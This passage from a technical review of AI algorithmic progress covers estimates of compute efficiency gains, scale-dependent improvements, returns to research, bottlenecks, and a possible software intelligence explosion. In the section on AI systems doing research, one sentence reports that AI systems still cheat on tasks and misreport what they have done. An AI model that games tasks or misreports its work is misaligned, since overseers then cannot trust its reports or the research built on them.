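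The rate also varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that models typically reach at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted the relationship to earlier generations and checked it against later ones. It held up well on four of six benchmarks, which suggests that newer models got little more out of the same pretraining compute. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. A general gain of several times a year would probably have raised scores on the other four benchmarks too, unless they had little room left to rise. The pattern fits more easily with developers concentrating on mathematics. Mertens and colleagues found a similar but much smaller difference, with shared efficiency gains of 7.5-fold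 on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems over the same period.

Progress in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, is almost unmeasured. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues deliberately excludes it. Later studies use benchmark scores, which reflect post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining because companies publish so little about the rest. Leaving out better post-training methods can make progress look too slow, while counting their benefits but not the compute they used can make it look too fast. The only yearly rate for post-training in Epoch AI's survey is 3 times per year, from Anthropic's safety policy, which describes it as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. The survey also lists a roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, but forecasters cannot tell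 from a single jump how often to expect another.

### When some developers have better software

The formula in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it treats all models released at the same time as having equally good software. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this can bias the whole estimate. Developers test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much compute to use. If that decision depends on how good the methods are, compute is correlated with the part of software quality that the formula omits, and the fit overestimates or underestimates the effect of compute.

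If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the advantage to size. It overstates β, the benefit of scale, and understates β_year, the effect of time. The estimate of algorithmic progress, β_year divided by β, is therefore too low.

The opposite is also plausible. A developer with better methods might take the lead with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, while a rival with worse methods compensates with a huge run. Large runs then seem to achieve less than they do, so the fit understates β and overstates algorithmic progress.

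Whitfill's evidence for an overestimate comes from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data. These gave a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Dividing by a β nine times larger makes the exponential growth rate nine times smaller. A gain of 2.7 times a year is a growth rate of about 1.0, and a ninth of that is 0.11, or a gain of about 1.12 times a year. The halving time would lengthen from 8.4 months to more than six years. Over five years, efficiency would improve less than twofold instead of about 140-fold.

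If selection explains the gap, the correction should be even larger. By Whitfill's derivation, a fit that understates β also overstates β_year, and both errors push the fraction in the same direction. But selection may not be the explanation, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponent and attributed it mainly to the sizes of the models in their data. They also point out that in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, loss fell with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, almost exactly what the Ho fit implies. Those experiments used a fixed type of model, so a low exponent can appear without selection.

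Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year and varied the correlation between hidden software quality and dataset size. The fitted estimate was a factor of about 1.2 a year at a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.5 at −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much software quality varies.

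The assumption of equal software quality is clearly wrong, given the variation that Mertens and colleagues found. Their regression includes a separate term for each major developer, which captures lasting differences in methods, data and the use of teacher models. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

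The direction of the resulting bias is less clear. Developers that build larger models appear somewhat less efficient in these data, which would mean that simpler fits overstate progress, but the relationship is not statistically significant. With the developer terms included, shared efficiency still improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of the data, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold per year. This is evidence against a true yearly factor as low as 1.1, but it is not conclusive, because a term for each developer cannot remove bias from differences among that developer's own models. Whitfill would prefer to address the bias with experiments in which the researcher sets compute and algorithms independently.

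### A check and an overall guess

One estimate avoids most of the statistics by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025), a small model with downloadable weights. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute the older methods would have needed to close the gap. The result implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year, or about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. Using models from one company removes differences between developers. But the estimate relies on a single benchmark, and part of gpt-oss-20b's advantage comes from inference compute, because it reasons before it answers.

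The table converts all rates to yearly factors. Intervals are 95% confidence intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Tracking | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
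| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Slope within model families | 6 | 1 to 50 (range across families) |
| Same | Same | Tracking | 10 | 2 to 400 (range) |
| Same | Same | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Tracking, then judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer terms | About 3.5 | Not given |
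| Epoch AI's post | Published estimates | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, so their lowest and highest values are not a range for any one rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites historical estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. The low figure is a rate for pretraining, and the high figure is Scher's weighted average for catch-up.

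The best guess, that efficiency improves tenfold a year, is from Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post and is the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study. It is higher than most of the statistical estimates and broader, because he means it to include post-training as well as pretraining. He also thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, in which case long-run averages would understate the current rate. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and trusts the broad conclusion that efficiency improves severalfold a year more than any particular number, because different approaches agree on it. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since nearly all the approaches use public data on the same few developers and share the same gaps in compute and post-training.

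## Efficiency gains that depend on the scale of training

A single yearly factor describes algorithmic progress well only if better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. If the saving grows with the size of the run, a field that keeps buying more compute will seem to keep finding better methods, even in years when it finds none. Epoch AI's post gives a reason to suspect that the saving does grow. At its best guess of 10 times a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different. Better data may explain part of the gain, and a few changes that save a larger share of compute in larger runs may explain another part.

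### Two loss curves with different slopes

Suppose that a model's loss, above the floor that remains at any scale, is a·C^(−α) for an old method and b·C^(−β) for a new one. On a graph with logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and the exponents set how steeply they fall. If f is the new method's gain at compute C, then:

a × C^(−α) = b × (C / f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

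If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's line is steeper (β greater than α), the gain grows with compute. If it is shallower, the gain shrinks, and in a large enough run the new method does worse than the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated these constants for two kinds of network. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies almost all current language models, lets each token draw directly on the others. For the LSTM, a is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a modern Transformer, b is 86.2 and β is 0.093. The formula then becomes:

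f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 |
| 10²² | 340 |

The efficiency gain also depends on which model's compute the forecaster holds fixed. The table fixes the LSTM's compute and shows how many times less a Transformer would need to match it. If the forecaster instead fixes the Transformer's compute, C, and calculates how many times more an LSTM would need, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1), which grows faster with compute. The same two curves therefore give a gain of 26 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP and 91 for a Transformer trained with the same amount.

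### Ablations and scaling runs

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a model with an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Most of the components turned out to matter little:

- Plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), needed 1.67 times as much compute as the modern one.
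- Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Applying it after each block of the network instead of before raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87.
- An older way of encoding word order cost a factor of 1.44, and an older activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, a factor of 1.17.
- The schedule for changing the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%.

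Gains like these do not simply multiply. Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the direct comparison gave 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a Model T engine might similarly run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. A forecaster who multiplies a list of published improvements would likewise overestimate their combined effect.

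The error from multiplying separate gains depends on how the combined gain is estimated. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55. Their combined gain is 1.33 when estimated from curves fitted across many model sizes, but 2.7 when estimated from individual training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues used scaling runs to test whether the gains change with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained "retro" Transformers, with the four later changes undone. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

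To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times less. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the gain from the four later changes is nearly constant. By the formula above, it roughly doubles as compute grows a millionfold. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

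Even the figure of 29 may involve some extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the tighter target, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual approximation. It had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter.

### Extending the curves to 2023

To estimate the gains over time, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves along the historical trend in training compute, which grew by a factor of 4.1 a year among notable models. They estimated that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Ho and colleagues had estimated it at 60-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had estimated it at 20- to 50-fold, and had already separated advances that work equally well at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale.

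The other gain that grows with scale comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The older rule works well enough at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but it wastes a growing share of compute in larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

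Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla gain from published formulas and did not test it experimentally. They also assume that developers followed the older rule before 2022, though they acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developer used.

For 2023 compute levels, the current version of their paper arrives at a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. Because the factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms:

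ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. The total is still well short of the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. Better tokenisers and better training data could account for much of the remaining factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated gains of 1.68 times from tokenisers and up to 3 times from data, but leave both out of the total because the estimates are so uncertain.

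Earlier versions of the paper gave larger totals that still circulate. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives 6,930 for 2023. The first version gave 21,400 for 2025, when training runs were larger.

These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The earlier estimate of 22,000 lies inside that range, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts it. In every variation, the Transformer and Chinchilla changes accounted for most of the gain. The claim that a few changes dominate is therefore more robust than any particular total, although it also assumes that the straight lines continue far beyond the data.

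Epoch AI's post calls this extrapolation heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude. The researchers had little compute, so their experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. Every run used passages of only 128 tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from better encoding of word order to depend on passage length.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training compute. The factor of 352 therefore applies only to the LSTM as it stood in 2017. It probably overstates how far behind the field would be today if nobody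 had invented the Transformer, because researchers would have kept improving the alternatives.

### Other methods, data and post-training

Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. The fastest trained a model with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. The trend may not be permanent. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) modified one of these optimisers and found a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and the speedup grew as training went on.

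Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may account for much of recent progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites a paper on data filtering that found the opposite pattern to the one for Transformers. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. This agrees with Patel and Han's suggestion that junk text harms small models more than large ones. If the result holds widely, small experiments exaggerate the value of filtering for frontier models.

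The study also doesn't cover post-training, and there is little evidence on it. Epoch AI's post cites experiments in which better algorithms for reinforcement learning changed the slope of the training curve. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. But while Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes with compute for pretraining loss, nobody has done this for post-training.

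In its post, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains cannot explain this improvement because they appear only as compute grows, and Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are therefore more useful for explaining pretraining progress up to 2023, when compute was growing fast, than for explaining progress since then.

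### Measured progress depends on the old method chosen

When a gain varies with scale, the rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that increase in size but are otherwise built the same way. These models use only some of their parameters to process each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them.

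The measured efficiency gain for this series depends on the baseline. Efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but by 0% relative to dense Transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts always saves a factor of 2. Over five years, the 63% rate compounds to an additional gain of about 11.5 times, even though the models are the same in both comparisons and nobody has improved the method.

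The zero depends on the assumed factor of 2, which is probably too low and may not be constant. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models grows with compute. It predicts a factor of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post that introduced the Gundlach paper, cited factors of 3 to 6 from another study, depending on how few parameters the model uses at once. The commenter added that mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter, so comparisons that use the same ratio for both designs put mixture-of-experts at a disadvantage and might miss its gains.

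With a growing advantage of this kind, the series would also show progress against dense Transformers, though probably at a different rate than against LSTMs. Even so, a high rate of progress measured against an old method does not guarantee any improvement over current ones.

### When compute growth slows

If developers keep the same method and increase compute by a factor of G each year, its measured gain over the old method grows each year by a factor of:

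G^(β/α − 1)

With the LSTM and Transformer exponents and compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, this factor is about 1.7, close to the 63% in the example. If compute only doubled each year, the factor would fall to 1.3. If compute stopped growing, it would fall to 1, meaning no measured progress. Compute and time rose together in the historical data, so a statistical model in which efficiency depends only on the date can attribute gains to the passage of time when they required larger training runs.

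Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so even the slower rate is a poor guide to a period without a comparable invention.

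A forecaster therefore cannot safely lower the growth rate of compute while leaving the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged, or draw the two rates from independent distributions. If developers run short of money, chips or electricity, algorithmic progress may slow too, which would further delay the forecast results.

Multiplying the two inputs can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer trains a Transformer with 100 times more compute and changes nothing else. On the Transformer's own curve, the loss above the floor falls by 35%. The Transformer's efficiency relative to LSTMs also improves about 6-fold, so effective compute rises about 600-fold. A forecaster who applies this 600-fold increase to the Transformer's curve will predict a fall of 45%, which is too large because the curve's steeper slope already includes the efficiency gain. Applying the same increase to the LSTM's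 curve correctly gives 35%, because effective compute was measured against LSTMs.

It is less clear how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Forethought points out that the lower past rate at fixed compute suggests slower progress, but that larger training runs may make different methods worth using. Researchers limited to 10²⁷ FLOP might find many improvements that were useless at 10¹⁸. Some readers of the forum post concluded that algorithms contribute little without more hardware, while another asked what a third change of slope might bring. Two such changes are too few to estimate how often they occur or how large the next would be.

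The same uncertainty affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year at every scale, developers could soon use a capped run of 10²⁴ FLOP to train models that once required far more compute. Forethought argues that if most gains appear only in larger runs, the cap would hold back capabilities for longer, and governments would have less reason to restrict research on algorithms as well.

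## Why the future rate may differ from the past rate

While algorithms improved, AI companies also rapidly increased their training compute, research staff, experimental compute and spending on data. The past rate of progress, even if measured perfectly, would show only how fast methods improve while all these inputs are growing quickly. To predict the rate when growth in one of them slows, or when AI systems take over the research, forecasters need a model of how research produces better methods.

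### How research effort becomes efficiency

Most of them use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some work on the same ideas. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β unless effort rises to compensate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance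 between parameters and training tokens.

Efficiency can keep growing at a constant rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In that case:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is called the returns to research. Both growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth by a factor of 3 a year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

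If research effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more slowly each year. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when effort levels off. With β = 1, the yearly gain falls to about 1.2-fold after five years, and the total gain over those years is 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold under continued tripling. With β = 0.48, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for a chess program, the total gain is about 15-fold.

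### The threshold of 1

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While people do the research, nothing special happens at r = 1. It becomes a threshold if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A, and the model becomes:

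growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a single AI system that writes one research paper a month and whose first two papers double its efficiency, so that the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern never broke, efficiency would become infinite after 8 months, so physical limits would have to end it at some point.

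Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first took a month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### What the estimates rest on

Erdil and colleagues' estimate for chess uses the most detailed data. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted improvements in its playing strength into the equivalent saving in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

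A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The shortcut works only when efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for long enough. This limitation matters for language models because researchers usually have only average growth rates for them.

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one average doubling time, 9 months, and the number of authors in the field. They combined these with loose prior assumptions and estimated returns of 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. The shortcut gives almost the same answer, 1.45, but this is weak confirmation because the prior assumptions already treat steady growth as the typical case.

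In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied a similar method to language models and computer vision, measuring effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability* lists their results as 1.89 for language and 1.26 for vision. The count of papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which owe much to work on computer vision.

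Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, so effort grew at about 1.15 a year. They took algorithmic progress to be about 1.1 a year, which puts the estimated returns at 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of effort and raise the estimated returns.

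Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. They acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Eth and Davidson compare doubling times in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and argue that such estimates do not count entirely new capabilities, which may matter more than efficiency.

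| Source | Field | Returns | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tests per day |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Authors |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Earlier estimates |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Papers |
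| Eth and Davidson | Several | Not given | 1 to 4 | Researchers |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Company staff |

Most of the central values are above 1, but several rows reuse the same few measurements, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The estimates also depend on the uncertain rate of past progress. Epoch AI says that the published returns assume algorithmic progress by a factor of about 3 a year, and that its own best guess of 10 would raise them several-fold. By the steady-growth formula, the increase is about twofold, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, however, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution. Forethought suggests that correcting for this could halve the returns.

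### Research staff

AI companies cannot keep hiring at their recent pace. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 64. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that frontier companies have thousands of researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software worldwide. To grow 64-fold, the frontier companies would therefore have to employ roughly the whole field.

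The effect of a hiring slowdown depends on what else counts as research effort. Suppose efficiency has been rising 3-fold a year, and staff growth falls from 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold a year. If staff is the only input, the steady-growth formula implies that algorithmic progress eventually falls to about 1.3-fold a year. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, and keeps growing as before, progress falls only to about 2.4-fold a year. Neither result depends on the returns to research, because the past rate already reflects them.

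Company headcounts may also exaggerate how much a fall in hiring would slow the growth of total effort on AI. Some of the growth in headcounts came from people leaving universities, where they were already working on AI, so total effort rose more slowly than company staff did.

### Compute for experiments

Many ideas that work in experiments on small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described this happening with many innovations. Epoch AI also says that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. If experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

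The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for compute and research labour at AI companies. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero. They had little data on research compute and wages, and propose randomised trials to settle the matter.

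Even a moderate elasticity can limit progress severely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which, at an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on compute and labour, lowering the elasticity to 0.61 reduces that limit to about threefold.

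Ho and Whitfill show that if compute for experiments stays fixed and has a weight of two-thirds, only a third of the returns to research remain. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below the threshold of 1. But if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the estimate for language models roughly doubles, from 0.63 to about 1.3.

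Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers evidence that many algorithmic improvements take little compute to develop. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half could have been developed under a cap of either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. This is some evidence against the assumption that compute for experiments must grow in proportion to compute for frontier training runs.

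But half of the improvements may account for much less than half of the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, most of the gain came from two scale-dependent changes. Developers also learned which low-compute ideas were worth keeping partly by using them in much larger models.

Compute for experiments would limit progress less if small experiments better predicted results at large scale, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly make this possible. More efficient training also reduces the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, but this does not help if a reliable test has to use a fixed share of the FLOP in a frontier run. AI systems that do research would add to the demand for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute that runs these systems and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs, and a shortage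 of either can hold back progress.

The same dependence on compute would affect ordinary forecasts long before any intelligence explosion. Under Ho and Whitfill's weights, if OpenAI's compute growth slowed from about 3.7-fold to 1.5-fold a year while hiring continued, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year.

### The supply of data

Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that part of algorithmic progress is learning the same things from less data. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

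A shortage of better data is harder to dismiss, because better data may account for much of past progress. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training material that developers can easily get from human experts or from things that people have built. Filtering web pages removes material far below this ceiling. Companies now pay experts for material close to it, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. With no examples above the ceiling to copy, AI systems would have to create their own, perhaps by using much more compute on each one.

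Forethought thinks they could do this, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces some solutions better than any human example. The approach works best where a computer can check the result quickly, as in mathematics or programming. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. Progress could therefore continue at its past pace in some subjects and slow in others, as Zhang and colleagues' results already suggest.

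AI systems would also have trouble learning methods they had just invented. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A new method would have no such material, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. Developers could have AI systems write this material, but that would take time and compute.

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, because they make every stage harder by about the same proportion. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the time needed. The assumption of a constant proportion is plausible but untested, and even a constant delay would substantially change a forecast of the yearly rate. If every improvement took 50% longer, a growth rate of 3x per year would fall to about 2.1x, and the gain over five years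 would fall from 243-fold to 39-fold. However, data quality has been approaching the human ceiling in many areas for some time, and Forethought thinks it plausible that progress in those areas has not slowed.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could make up for slower hiring, and companies already use them heavily. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own figures. In May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

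These figures do not measure how much faster the research goes, because besides writing code, someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 26% no longer takes any human time, people move to the other 74%, and research needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If none of the extra effort is duplicated, algorithmic progress rises from 3 times a year to about 4.4 times. AI help with the remaining work would increase this figure, while time spent on supervision would reduce it. A change from 3 to 4.4 would be hard to detect, because both values lie well inside Ho and colleagues' interval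 of 1.8 to 6.3 for the past rate.

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The evidence so far shows rapid automation of research tasks but not faster algorithmic progress, although the available measurements could easily miss a moderate speedup.

If automation became complete, the pace of progress would depend heavily on the returns to research, r. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability* also accounts for tasks that AI systems cannot yet do, and progress keeps accelerating in about half of its simulations.

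The Jones model may overstate what a sudden increase in researchers can achieve. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model has no firm limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress immediately. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for results; a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the runs, or repeatedly improve one model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

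In Epoch AI's post, Anson Ho leans against an intelligence explosion because he expects compute to be a strong constraint. He asks why nobody has already found large improvements at fixed training compute if they are easy to find. He still puts about a 15% chance on something like a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year.

### Breakthroughs

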